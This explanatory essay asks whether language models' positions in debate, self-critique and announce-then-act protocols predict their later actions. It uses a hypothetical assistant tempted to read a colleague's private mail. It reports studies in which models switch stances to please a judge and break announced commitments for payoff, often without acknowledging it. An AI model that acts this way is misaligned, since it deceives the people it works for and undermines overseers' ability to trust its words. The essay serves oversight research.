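# Do a language model's commitments in debate and self-critique predict its behaviour?

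## Debate, self-critique and what counts as a commitment

A large language model is a computer program that learns, from a very large body of text, to continue the text it receives. Chat assistants run on such models, as do agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as a browser or a mailbox. Developers and researchers have two models debate a question, have a model criticise its own work, or ask it to announce what it will do before it acts. Some want better answers, and some want a way to supervise systems whose work people cannot easily check. Each exchange leaves a record of the positions a model took before it went on to do other things.

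We don't yet know whether that record predicts how the model will act. Suppose a model argues in a debate that an assistant must not read private mail. Later, working as an office assistant, it has to find out which days a colleague was travelling. It could spend a long time sorting through a shared folder of receipts to work out the dates, or it could open the colleague's mailbox and find them at once.

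### Debate before a judge

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed two-sided debate as a way to train systems on questions too hard for a person to judge directly. The game has five steps:

1. Both agents see a question.
2. Each agent states its answer (the two answers may be the same).
3. The agents take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides who won.
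5. One agent's win is the other's loss, and each plays to maximise its own chance of winning.

Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a question about where to go on holiday. The agent Alice answers Alaska and the agent Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes only two weeks. If Alice had dropped Alaska and proposed Hawaii instead of objecting about the passport, they argue, Bob should win, because Bali was a sufficient answer to Alaska and an agent that switches its argument admits defeat.

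This strictness is needed because the proposal rests on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, and a debater can only refute a statement that stays fixed. In one of the paper's mathematical examples, Alice states how many prime numbers there are up to some huge number and how many there are up to half of it, which gives a count for each half. If her total is false, her count for at least one half must be false too. Bob points to that half, Alice splits it again, and they continue until they disagree about a single number, which the judge can test. A judge who could not count all the primes can still catch the lie, but only because Alice cannot change her earlier figures.

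The general result has the same structure. H(q, x, y) is the judge's verdict on a question q after Alice's statement x and Bob's reply y. Alice can force a win if some x makes the judge side with her whatever Bob replies (∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1), and every further turn adds a quantifier. With perfect play over polynomially many turns, a judge who can run only polynomial-time checks can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can decide with a polynomial amount of memory. A judge who sees only single answers can settle only problems in NP, whose solutions are easy to check. Irving and colleagues call this an analogy. In their one small experiment, two agents revealed pixels of an image to a classifier that saw nothing else of it, and with six pixels the classifier's accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9%.

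Arguments in ordinary language are harder to check than arithmetic. The system that wins the judge's approval gets the reward, and *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) examines when the answer that convinces the judge is also accurate. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), debaters argued in free text and quoted evidence from a source to which the judges had only limited access. The judges gave probabilities so they could express uncertainty, and they were able to discern the truth from the debates.

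In the 2018 proposal, the debates serve mainly as training. After training, the system can stop at step 2 and give its answer without a debate, so any honesty it learned from debating has to carry over to answers that no opponent contests.

### Peers, self-critique and announcements

Multi-agent debate among peers has no judge. Several models, or several copies of one model, answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own, for a fixed number of rounds or until they agree. *An Explanation-oriented Inquiry Dialogue Game for Expert Collaborative Recommendations* (Shaheen, Budzynska and Sierra, 2025) gives an invented medical conversation of this kind between experts, who could be people or programs. One expert reads a patient's fatigue and weight gain as depression. A colleague says her dry skin and family history of autoimmune disease suggest an underactive thyroid.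 The first expert answers "You might be right" and recommends blood tests.

The philosopher Douglas Walton would not call that a debate, because in *Commitment, Types of Dialogue, and Fallacies* (1993) he reserves the word for a contest whose real goal is to persuade a third party. He distinguishes this from critical discussion, in which the speakers try to resolve their own difference by argument. The distinction matters when inferring a model's positions from a transcript. A model arguing before a judge loses if it concedes, so it may keep defending a thesis that it would have dropped in another setting. In a discussion among peers, it may drop a sound thesis because the others disagreed.

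Self-critique needs only one model. The model produces an answer or a plan, and a further prompt asks it to check that output against a list of rules or just to look for mistakes. The model then usually revises its output. The office assistant might draft a plan that begins with the colleague's mailbox and then write, in its critique, that the plan intrudes on the colleague's privacy. In writing this, the assistant takes a position on private mail, just as it would in a debate speech, though nobody argued the other side. Some developers then train models on the revised answers, as Anthropic did in Constitutional AI.

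In an announce-then-act protocol the model first states what it will do and then does it, or fails to. "I will use the receipts" concerns one act by one speaker, and the check is easy. A thesis about what assistants in general must not do forecasts nothing until the model also counts the case in front of it as one that the thesis covers, and there is plenty of room to go wrong at that step. (Game theorists speak of cheap talk where an announcement costs nothing and nobody punishes a breach.)

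### The commitment store

In *Fallacies* (1970), the logician Charles Hamblin described a way to identify speakers' commitments in a dialogue without examining their minds. He treated dialogue as a game in which some rules determine what a speaker may say next and others govern a commitment store for each speaker. Course notes from McMaster University explain that this store keeps track of the commitments the speaker makes at each turn. The table below follows two such stores through a four-line dialogue about private mail.

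| Move | A's store afterwards | B's store afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A claims that an assistant must not read private mail. | must not read | empty |
| 2. B claims that an assistant may read it, and asks A for a reason. | must not read | may read |
| 3. A answers that mail holds what people wrote in confidence, and asks B for a reason in turn. | must not read; mail holds confidences | may read |
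| 4. B has no reason to give. It retracts its claim and concedes that mail holds confidences. | must not read; mail holds confidences | mail holds confidences |

Speakers add a proposition to their store when they claim it or give it as a reason. Conceding copies one of the opponent's propositions into the speaker's store, retracting removes a proposition, and asking a question changes nothing. B has lost this dialogue, but B's store does not contain A's thesis and no longer contains anything on whether an assistant may read mail.

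The sentence about confidences is now in both stores, but it commits A and B to different things. A asserted it and has to defend it if B asks. B only conceded it, so A can build on it in argument but has no right to demand B's grounds, because someone who concedes a point may be taking it on trust. Walton and his fellow philosopher Erik Krabbe worked out this difference in *Commitment in Dialogue* (1995). *The Problem of Retraction in Critical Discussion* (Krabbe, 1999) summarises and extends that work.

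A speaker who retracts a reason also loses the other reasons that were combined with it, though the thesis itself stands. A speaker who retracts the thesis loses all or part of the dialogue. Krabbe nevertheless insists that retraction must be allowed, since every successful critical discussion ends with one: the proponent gives up the thesis, or the opponent gives up the doubt. A test of whether a model keeps its commitments should therefore start from its commitment store at the end of the dialogue, because the opening speech may be out of date by then.

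A speaker can be committed to a claim without believing it. Mackenzie (2011), in *What Hamblin's Book Fallacies Was About*, recalls that Hamblin preferred the word "accepted" to "believed", and that inner states played no part in the theory. The theory relies on a rule instead. A speaker who has agreed that every human is mortal and that Socrates is human may not question whether Socrates is mortal without first taking back one of the premises. The rule applies equally to sincere speakers and to those who are only playing a part.

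Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, built a platform on which a language model labels each sentence of a debate as one of six moves (claim, why, since, concede, retract or question) and updates the record of each speaker's commitments. The model also judges whether two differently worded sentences express the same proposition. If it mislabels a sentence, it can record a commitment that nobody made. A debate ends when a speaker concedes the opponent's original claim or withdraws their own, and counts as a draw after 40 turns. In 192 debates on British politics between 13 students and nine configurations of language models, crowdworkers ranked all nine configurations above every student for persuasiveness. The models did substantially worse on the outcomes of the debates, where the students remained competitive.

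The same experiment shows that a debater's store can be far from what the debater believes. Robinson and colleagues told each debater whether to argue from the left or from the right, and the students had agreed to do both, so a student could fill one store with left-wing claims and another with right-wing ones. De Wynter and Yuan (2025), in *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs*, had their model infer the user's view and then take the opposite one. With a user who distrusts mail-reading assistants, that model would have defended them. In these cases the experimenter assigned the side. When a model chooses its own side, the store is more likely to show something about the model, though the wording of the question may still have determined the choice.

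Walton defines commitment more broadly than Hamblin does. In his example, Smith often tells his wife that family comes before work, but then wants to stay in a business meeting while their sick daughter waits at day care. When his wife says, "You don't practice what you preach!", she is appealing to commitments inferred from his conduct. Walton calls these dark-side commitments, and calls those that a speaker openly takes on in the dialogue light-side commitments. The broader sense suits the study of fallacies, but it is awkward for testing whether commitments predict conduct, because the commitments are already partly defined by conduct. The narrower sense is better for that purpose. It treats a commitment as a position that others can hold a speaker to because of what the speaker said in the dialogue, whether or not the speaker believes it.

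### Predicting and binding

Whether a commitment predicts action is a descriptive question, separate from the normative question of whether it binds the speaker, so that acting against it would be a fault. The two questions can have different answers. Krabbe describes someone who promises to be home at six for dinner with guests and later calls to say that it will be ten. The promise exposes the latecomer to severe questioning, even if everybody who knows this person had expected ten all along. A long record of late arrivals may predict lateness very well without binding the person to anything.

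People's professed beliefs predict their behaviour only loosely, and dishonesty is only part of the reason. *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* considers people who sincerely endorse a claim whenever they think about it, but whose spontaneous reactions and decisions conflict with it. It would not be quite right to say either that they believe the claim or that they lack the belief. So a mismatch between a model's argument and its behaviour doesn't by itself show that the argument was a pretence.

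A log of the files the office assistant opened would be enough to check whether it kept to its thesis about private mail. Whether it owed anyone that restraint can't be determined from any log, because it depends on whether the norms of argument apply outside the argument, and on whether a language model can undertake a commitment in the philosopher Robert Brandom's full sense, where a speaker who asserts something takes on a responsibility to justify it.

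### How words and action could come to agree

Suppose the assistant sorts the receipts without opening the mailbox. Its behaviour could match its argument for any of three reasons.

1. One disposition lies behind both. The model already tends to treat private mail as off limits, and the tendency shows in the debate and again at work. The debate reveals it and changes nothing.
2. The transcript acts on the model. A language model produces each new stretch of text from the text before it, and several pages of argument against reading mail, if they are still there, can steer what comes next.
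3. Somebody trains the model on the dialogue. If developers reward the winning speeches, or tune the model on answers that it revised after a self-critique, they alter the parameters that produce its later conduct.

More than one of these may be at work at once, or none, because a model's actions can match its position without being related to it. If the model leaves the mailbox shut in 95 of 100 runs after arguing against reading private mail, and also in 95 of 100 after arguing for it, its actions match its words in nearly every run of the first kind, but knowing its position doesn't help predict what it does. Agreement counts as carry-over only when knowing the position improves the prediction.

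The possible causes of carry-over depend on where the task arrives. If the request for the travel dates comes in the same session, with the debate still in the model's context, any carry-over is same-context carry-over, and any of the three routes could have produced it. If the request opens a new session without the debate, any carry-over is fresh-context carry-over, and the transcript cannot have produced it. An agent that has copied its debating points into notes it keeps between sessions is not really starting afresh. To tell an existing disposition from an effect of training, researchers would give the same task to a copy of the model from before the training.

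Assigning sides at random allows a sharper test. If an experimenter tosses a coin to decide which side the model defends, the side cannot reflect the model's dispositions. It may still predict what the model does while the transcript is in its context, but it should not predict behaviour in a fresh session unless someone has trained the model on the debate in the meantime.

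## The view that argued positions reveal a lasting disposition

On this view, the office assistant that chose to argue against reading private mail will probably not read it, because the same tendency produces both the argument and the restraint.

The argument for this view is that the same parameters produce a model's debate speeches and, when it works as an agent, the command that opens a mailbox. Developers train the model to behave like one recognisable assistant across many conversations and tasks, so training that makes it more discreet in conversation plausibly makes it more discreet at work. Choosing a side in a debate also resembles choosing what to do. In both cases the model has to weigh the colleague's privacy against the usefulness of the travel dates, and it would be odd if it usually favoured privacy in one setting and usually favoured the dates in the other.

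The view also requires a model's positions to be stable. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) counts a model as believing something if it consistently says so when asked directly, and reports that models can have fairly coherent beliefs in this sense. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of whether models lie, found that the stated beliefs of larger models pass consistency checks more often. If that trend holds, a position taken in debate should become better evidence of a lasting disposition as models grow. But both papers measure consistency between answers to questions, and *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* warns that this consistency may not extend to other contexts. It may therefore not carry over to a task such as managing someone's email.

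The fact that a model debates and acts with the same parameters also doesn't show that it will act as it argues, since those parameters can produce a good speech in favour of reading the mail. A speech is evidence of how a model will act only if models that would respect privacy behave differently in the debate from models that wouldn't.

### How much a side tells us

Suppose half of all models would respect private mail when working as office assistants, and an experimenter lets each model choose its side in a debate about privacy. Of the models that would respect privacy, 80% choose the pro-privacy side, and so do 30% of the others. In a group of 200 models, 80 that would respect privacy and 30 that would not choose that side. So about 73% of the models that argue for privacy (80 of 110) would also respect it.

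The same calculation in odds is:

odds after the choice = odds before × P(side | respects privacy) / P(side | does not)

The fraction at the end is the likelihood ratio. Here it is 0.8 / 0.3, or about 2.7, so the odds go from 1:1 to 2.7:1. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

| What the experimenter sees | Among models that would respect privacy | Among the others | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the model respects privacy |
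|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model chooses the pro-privacy side | 80% | 30% | 2.7 | 73% |
| Model chooses the opposite side | 20% | 70% | 0.29 | 22% |
| Coin toss gives the model the pro-privacy side | 50% | 50% | 1 | 50% |

Even when models freely choose which side to argue, more than a quarter of those that defend privacy would open the mailbox. Two independent choices to defend privacy would raise the probability that a model leaves the mailbox closed to about 88%, but a second answer to the same question mostly repeats the first. A choice about medical records or location data would add more evidence.

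The coin toss makes the side itself worthless as evidence, but how the model defends that side could still reveal a disposition. A model that would respect privacy might argue less persuasively for reading the mail, be less confident of winning, or concede. Suppose 30% of the respectful models concede when assigned that side and 10% of the others do. A concession then has a likelihood ratio of 3 and raises the probability that the model is respectful from 50% to 75%, slightly more than a free choice did. A debate without a concession lowers it only to 44%. Several experiments have measured how models defend assigned sides.

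### Debaters with and against their prior stances

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, looked for signs of models' own beliefs in how they debate. They used 300 questions with no agreed answer, mostly moral scenarios, such as whether a web developer at a social media platform should disable all privacy settings to make money from the data. They asked o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each question five times, requiring a clear stance in at most 50 words, and took each model's most common answer as its prior stance. They then reworded the questions and dropped every scenario on which any model became inconsistent, which left 145.

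These stances, which the paper calls beliefs, are stated preferences, since the web developer exists only in the prompt. The filter removed more than half of the scenarios, so the experiment covers the positions on which the models were most stable, where a disposition should be easiest to find.

Each model then chose a side. The prompt set the goal of convincing the judge and described the judge's character, which the researchers had designed to clash with the model's prior stance. In one case, the model had put duty above retribution, and the judge was vindictive and inclined towards vigilante justice. The models often abandoned their prior stance for the one that would suit the judge, but they rarely did so when the prompt left out the judge's character. The difference was statistically significant (p < 0.0001) both in debate and in consultancy, where a single model argues for an answer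 and the judge asks it questions. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash switched more often in consultancy, while the two OpenAI models switched more often in debate.

This weakens the view, because a choice made to please a judge is poor evidence of the model's disposition. Suppose everyone knows that the judge cares about privacy, and 95% of the models that would respect privacy choose the pro-privacy side, as do 85% of the others. Choosing that side then raises the probability that a model would respect privacy from 50% to only 53%. A choice that goes against the judge's views is stronger evidence. If the judge scorns privacy, and 40% of the models that would respect it still defend it, compared with 5% of the others, then a model that defends privacy has an 89% chance of respecting it. (These figures are invented too.) An experimenter who wants to learn about a model's dispositions should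 therefore pay most attention to the sides it picks against its audience's views.

Defenders of the view can fairly reply that the results with personas do not necessarily show that the models' stances were weak. As Carro and colleagues point out, the instruction to persuade conflicted with keeping to the prior stance. Without the persona, models nearly always chose the side that matched their stance. However, the models were not given a chance to act. The match is only between their answers to two almost identical questions, what they would do and which of two actions they would defend.

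A model working as an office assistant usually has an audience, as it does in a debate. If it argues for privacy because the judge favours that side, it might also open a private mailbox because an impatient manager wants the travel dates. If we count this tendency to please as a lasting disposition, we would predict whether the model opens the mailbox from what the manager wants, and its argument for privacy would add little.

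The debates had two formats. In simultaneous debates, each model argued both sides of every question and wrote its speech for each round before seeing the other's. In sequential debates, one model chose its side, the other took the remaining side, and the second speaker could reply to the first within the same round. Debaters had three turns of about 200 words each and were told not to concede. The judge was a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, which played no persona and was told to be objective.

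Carro and colleagues scored persuasiveness with Elo ratings, in which a lead of 100 points means an expected win rate of about 64%. In the simultaneous debates, o3 had by far the highest overall rating, at +110.7, and Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest, at −88.3. All four models had higher ratings when they argued for their prior stance than against it. In the sequential debates, this gap was fairly small for o3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The second speaker in those debates had a clear advantage in five of the six pairings. Consultants also won more often when arguing for their prior stance, whether they had chosen it or the experimenters had assigned it.

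The view predicts that a model will have an advantage when arguing in line with its prior stance, even if the side is assigned, but the judge could have produced this advantage. When the same question came up repeatedly with different debaters, the judge picked the same side about 85% of the time, and Carro and colleagues infer that its prior beliefs played a substantial role. For example, one scenario involves somebody offering a bribe to a judge in court. If the debate judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, already thinks that the bribe should be refused, the debater who argues for refusal tends to win. If most debaters also favour refusal beforehand, the ratings will show an advantage for arguing in line with one's stance, even if no debater argues any better for it. Making each model argue both sides doesn't remove the problem, because it evens out differences between the models but not between the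 sides. It would help to use questions on which the debaters disagree with one another, or a judge that disagrees with all of them.

When GPT-5-chat compared pairs of arguments that a model had written about the same scenario, however, it rated those against the model's prior stance as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence than those for it. Carro and colleagues suggest that this may be because lying takes effort and leads people to tell more elaborate stories, though they doubt how far this applies to AI systems. It is therefore hard to infer a model's prior stance from a single speech. A defence of privacy might win because the model already favoured privacy, or it might be clear and well evidenced because the model was arguing against its prior stance.

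Persuasiveness and quality are both properties of what a model says. A defender of this view can argue that a stance is more than an accident of wording if it persists through five repetitions and a rewording, and still shows when the model has to argue the other side. That may well be right, but only a session with a real mailbox would show whether the stance also persists when the model is working rather than arguing.

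### Debaters who undercut their own side

A concession is harder to explain by the judge's preferences. In Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, models debated questions about science-fiction stories that the judge could not read. The experimenters gave one debater the right answer to defend and the other a plausible wrong one. Debaters with the wrong answer often admitted or hinted that it was wrong, even when the prompt told them not to. GPT-4 did the same on abstract algebra problems under ordinary prompts, but almost never when it was prompted first to say which mistake could lead to the wrong answer and then to write out the faulty solution as a confident student would.

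Concessions therefore do reveal something about a model even when its position is assigned, though a change of prompt can prevent this. In these cases they revealed mostly knowledge, because the debaters had the story in front of them and could tell which answer it supported. A model that can't keep defending a false claim about a plot may still have no difficulty opening a mailbox.

The defenders' best reply is that conceding against instructions is itself a small example of behaviour. The prompt told the model to defend the answer, and the model disobeyed in favour of honesty even though it had something to lose. If developers trained the model to avoid deceiving people, we might expect that training to make it report honestly on its work too. This is a reasonable guess about honesty, but it is less clear that it extends to privacy, since the assistant could read the colleague's mail and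 then truthfully report that it had.

Khan and colleagues found that debaters were also more persuasive when arguing for the right answer than for the wrong one, and the gap widened as debaters became more persuasive. Human judges reached 88% accuracy with debates, against 60% without help. The story being debated may again explain this, because it contains better quotations for the right answer. The gap also depended on having an opponent. When the researchers selected a lone consultant's arguments for persuasiveness, consultants with the wrong answer gained more than those with the right one, and the judge's accuracy fell. A model that has learned to persuade a judge when nobody argues against it may therefore reveal less of what it knows.

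### Confidence in winning

Models assigned a side in a debate tend to expect to win, which may suggest that they don't argue half-heartedly for positions they don't share. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) had models debate from assigned sides and rate their own chance of winning as the debate went on. Only one side can win, so the ratings should average 50%, but the average started at 72.9% and rose to 83.3%. Confidence rose even when a model debated a copy of itself, and even when the prompt stated that its chance was exactly 50%.

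Ratings this high on both sides are weak evidence of a disposition. If models that would respect privacy and models that wouldn't both put their chances of winning at 73% whichever side they get, the rating has a likelihood ratio of 1 and can't distinguish between them. A rise during the debate doesn't show what the model was like beforehand either, because arguing may have caused it, much as people who write an essay for a position sometimes come to favour that position more.

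Two other studies support the same conclusion, although their models defended their own answers. In *CRAwDAD* (2025), two models debate questions about cause and effect. A model that defended its answer against criticism did not become less confident, and when a model gave in, it often became more confident in its opponent's answer. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (Kumaran and colleagues, 2025) found that models gain confidence in an answer from having chosen it and then resist changing it, but also give too much weight to advice that contradicts them. This kind of confidence seems to depend heavily on what has just happened in the conversation.

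Defenders of the disposition view can still ask for a better comparison, in which the same model rates its chances of winning on both sides of the same question. General overconfidence would then cancel out. A model that gives itself an 85% chance when arguing for privacy and a 70% chance when arguing against it has shown a leaning, even though both numbers are too high. This comparison would be worth trying, but the ratings would still be forecasts about a judge, and the model would face no penalty for getting them wrong. A model may expect to win with a thesis it would never act on, simply because it expects the judge to be sympathetic.

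### Defending what one is confident of

The last piece of evidence concerns answers that a model gives without being assigned a side. The stronger a disposition is, the harder it should be to argue the model out of it. *Do Large Language Models Defend Their Beliefs Consistently?* turns this into a standard, under which a model is belief-consistent if, on average, it does not give way more often on answers it is more confident of. A model can be stubborn or deferential in general and still meet this standard.

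Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, tested seven models on questions about code, general facts, graduate-level science and school mathematics. After the model answered, the user objected, for instance by saying the answer was incorrect, and the researchers recorded whether the model kept its answer. They measured confidence separately, from the probability the model gave to "true" over "false" when asked whether its answer was true. For three open models, they also measured it by drawing 100 new answers and counting how many agreed with the original. They sorted the answers into ten bands of confidence and computed the rank correlation between confidence and how often the model kept its answer. A correlation of +1 means that the model kept its answers more often in each higher band, and −1 means the opposite.

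With the true-or-false measure, GPT-4o scored 0.84 on average and GPT-4o mini 0.88. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most accurate model in the test, scored only 0.44, so more accurate models are not always more consistent on this measure. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.04. On general facts it scored −0.89, giving up its most confident answers most readily. When the researchers used the 100 fresh answers instead, it scored +0.64 on the same questions. Because the two measures gave opposite results here, researchers need to decide how to identify a model's firmest beliefs before testing whether it acts on them.

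Still, most of the averages are clearly positive, and other work agrees in part. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) found that lower initial confidence predicts giving way under persuasion. Pal and colleagues also improved some models' scores by prompting them to stick to confident beliefs and be flexible about the rest. Defenders of the view take such results as a sign that there is a disposition behind the stated position, strong enough that objections have to overcome it. A temptation during a task, such as using a mailbox that would save an hour of sorting receipts, might have to overcome it too.

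However, repeating an answer under challenge doesn't show that a model will act on it, and the challenges concerned facts and calculations, where the models had nothing to lose by holding firm. When Pal and colleagues asked the same models to bet on prediction markets, many of the bets went against the probabilities the models had given. Studies that compare models' stated values with their choices have found similar inconsistencies.

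## The view that argued positions are moves in a game

On this view, a model takes whatever position works in the current exchange. The office assistant argued against reading private mail because that side would win over the judge, or because the prompt called for a defender of privacy. Its speech helps predict what it will say when the other debater objects, but not whether it will open the mailbox later, when it has no judge to persuade and a manager is waiting for the travel dates.

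The case for this view rests on how people set up these exchanges. A debater wins by persuading the judge, a group of peers finishes when it agrees, and a model critiquing itself has been prompted to find faults. The goal of the exchange already explains what the model said, so we don't need to assume a lasting disposition as well. In the debates run by Carro and colleagues, models dropped their prior stances to suit the judge, which fits this explanation.

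The view draws on an account of model speech as role-play and on the economic theory of cheap talk, and the two predict different behaviour. If the model is speaking as a character, it should keep acting as that character would for as long as the text sustains the role. If its words are signals it can send to listeners without penalty, it should take whatever action gives it the best outcome once they have reacted.

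### Playing a character

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) sets out the role-play account, in which a chat assistant plays a part that isn't fixed in advance. The assistant generates a distribution over the characters that fit the text so far, and narrows it as the conversation goes on. The paper compares the assistant to an improv performer.

Suppose a prompt asks the model to defend privacy in a debate. Many characters would fit, including a civil-liberties lawyer, a student who can argue any side, and a hypocrite who reads colleagues' mail. The lawyer and the hypocrite would give much the same speech, so the speech does little to distinguish them. If the request for the travel dates comes in the same session, the model will probably continue as one of the characters that fit the speech, and most defenders of privacy would not open the mailbox. In a new session, the debate is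 no longer in the context, and the model starts again from the characters that fit an office assistant. The account therefore predicts some carry-over from the debate within the same context, but none in a fresh one.

The 2023 paper offers role-play as a way to use words such as "belief" and "goal" about models without mistaking them for human beings, though it concedes that the metaphor is imperfect. The framing doesn't specify how wide the distribution of possible characters is when a session begins. If developers have trained a model so that nearly every session starts with the same discreet assistant, that assistant will appear both in the debate and in the office, and the role-play account will predict the same behaviour as the disposition view. The disagreement is therefore about how much of the character is present before anyone types a prompt.

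A model may not stay in character for even one session. *Role-Playing Agents Driven by Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of systems that play characters, reports that these systems tend to fall out of character in long dialogues, after changes of scenario and in simulations of decision-making. The travel-dates task involves both a change of scenario and a decision. The survey also describes a dataset of self-questioning by 4,000 characters, built to train models that keep their personality better. How long a model stays in character seems to depend on its training as well as on the prompt.

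### When costless talk is credible

Cheap talk has no direct effect on payoffs (Crawford, 1998, *A Survey of Experiments on Communication via Cheap Talk*), but it doesn't follow that nobody should believe it. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, reject two assumptions they say economists sometimes make, that communication generally leads to efficient results and that talk is never credible because it doesn't directly affect payoffs.

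Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published the standard model of cheap talk in 1982. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) summarises the theory. It is always possible for free messages to carry no information, but they can inform when the speaker's and the listener's interests are close enough.

A small example shows what "close enough" means. An assistant knows how many hours a task needs, and every length from 0 to 10 is equally likely. The manager wants to allot exactly what the task needs, while the assistant wants one hour more. Exact reports can't work, because a manager who believed them would give the assistant a reason to add an hour every time. But the assistant can honestly give a rough report, saying "short" for tasks under 3 hours and "long" for the rest. The manager then allots the average of each group, 1.5 or 6.5 hours. If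 the task needs exactly 3 hours, the assistant would like 4, which is 2.5 away from both allotments, so either word suits it equally well. It prefers to say "short" for shorter tasks and "long" for longer ones, so it has no reason to misreport.

If the assistant wants b extra hours, the dividing line falls at 5 − 2b hours, or 3 hours when b = 1. Once b reaches 2.5, the line is at zero, so no task counts as "short" and the manager learns nothing from what the assistant says.

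Announcements of what the speaker will do need different tests, and game theorists use two. An announcement is self-committing if the speaker would want to carry it out once the listeners believe it. It is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listeners to believe it only when it is true. "I'll be at the north entrance", said to a friend the speaker hopes to meet, passes both. Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, studied firms deciding whether to enter a market with room for only one. Free announcements helped them coordinate, but only partly if their interests conflicted even slightly.

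A debater in front of a judge does badly on the second test. It argues to get the judge to accept its thesis, whether or not the thesis is true and whether or not the debater would act on it.

### Five diners and one bill

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* and *When Agents Lie* (both Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested announcements directly, using the same six games, in which players announce an action and then choose one. In one game, the Diner's Dilemma, five diners agree to split a bill equally. An expensive dish costs 8 dollars and gives the diner 10 dollars' worth of enjoyment, while a cheap dish costs 2 and gives 5.

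payoff = own enjoyment − (total bill / 5)

A diner who switches from the cheap meal to the expensive one gains 5 in enjoyment and adds 6 to the bill, but pays only a fifth of the increase, or 1.20. The diner's net gain from switching is 3.80, whatever the others order.

| Other diners who order expensive | Payoff from ordering cheap | Payoff from ordering expensive |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 6.80 |
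| 1 | 1.80 | 5.60 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 4.40 |
| 3 | −0.60 | 3.20 |
| 4 | −1.80 | 2.00 |

The switch also costs the other four diners 1.20 each, or 4.80 together, so the group loses a dollar. If everybody reasons this way, everybody orders the expensive dish and earns 2.00, although each would have earned 3.00 if all five had ordered the cheap one. Everyone ordering the expensive dish is the game's Nash equilibrium, meaning that no diner can gain by changing only their own order.

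Now suppose that all five diners announce the cheap dish. Each earns 3.00 if they all keep to it. If one diner orders the expensive dish instead, that diner earns 6.80 and the others earn 1.80 each. A diner who had announced the expensive dish would lose 3.80 by ordering the cheap one, so a diner gains by breaking an announcement only if it was for the cheap dish, the generous choice.

"I'll order cheap" therefore fails the first test, because the speaker still gains by ordering the expensive dish when everyone believes the announcement. It also fails the second test if some listeners tend to match what others promise. Each diner who switches from expensive to cheap saves the speaker 1.20, whatever the speaker plans to order, so the most profitable plan with such listeners is to announce cheap and order expensive.

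The game called Weakest Link has the opposite incentive. Each player chooses an effort from 0 to 5 and earns three times the lowest effort in the group minus twice their own. If all choose 5, each earns 5. A player who expects 5 from the others does best to match them, because dropping to 4 saves 2 in effort but loses 3 in reward. A player who announces a higher effort but secretly plans to choose 0 earns 0 whatever the others do, so they gain nothing from the lie. If models treat their announcements purely as moves, they should break them often in the diners' game and seldom in Weakest Link.

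### Announcements that the experimenters wrote

In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi and colleagues tested nine models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each game had one round and three to five players, only one of which was a real model. The prompt contained the rules, an instruction to maximise the model's own payout, and the actions that the model and the other players had announced. The model then chose its action and gave brief reasons. Shi and colleagues ran every distinct combination of announcements five times and took the most common choice.

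Averaged over models and games, the action differed from the announcement in 56.6% of scenarios. Individual models averaged from 29.4% (Qwen3-30B) to 68.2% (Gemini 3 Flash), and group size made little difference. Models broke their announcements 72.9% of the time when doing so would help them without harming the group, and 38.4% of the time when it would help them at the group's expense. The gap suggests that harm to the others deterred some models, although the two kinds of opportunity mostly arise in different games.

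However, the experimenters wrote every announcement, so these were not the models' own commitments. The model first learned of each one by reading in the prompt that it had "publicly announced" something. The experimenters did this so that every model would face the same temptations. Shi and colleagues argue that models which abandon assigned announcements would probably abandon their own too, but that doesn't follow, because a speaker may well feel free to abandon an announcement somebody else wrote and still keep to one it chose.

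The design makes the 56.6% figure less striking. The experimenters assigned every possible announcement, so a model that ignored its announcements would break half of them in the three games with two actions and five out of six in the three games with six actions. That averages 66.7%, the same as GPT-5-mini's rate, so the announcements seem to have predicted nothing about that model's actions. The overall average is lower, so the announcements apparently influenced some other models. Qwen3-30B, for instance, never broke an announcement in Public Goods, a game about paying into a shared pool.

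A model can often break its announcements and still be perfectly predictable from them. In the game El Farol, players choose whether to go to a bar that is pleasant only if fewer than half of them go. With three players, Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke its announcement in all six scenarios, staying at home whenever it announced "go" and going whenever it announced "stay". Anyone who knew this could have predicted its action by reversing the announcement.

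Shi and colleagues also had GPT-5.1 read the reasoning behind 20,428 broken announcements and score how far the model acknowledged the break. In 49.6% of them the reasoning never mentioned the announcement, and in another 4.3% it mentioned the announcement without acknowledging any change. The researchers conclude that most of the breaking looks like unreflective pursuit of payoff, with little deliberate deception. These unacknowledged breaks are a narrow majority, at 53.9%, and their share varied widely between models, from 85% for GPT-5-mini and 89% for GPT-5-nano to 29% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 21% for Qwen3-235B. The prompt asked for brief reasons, and a model that had never made the announcement had no particular reason to mention it.

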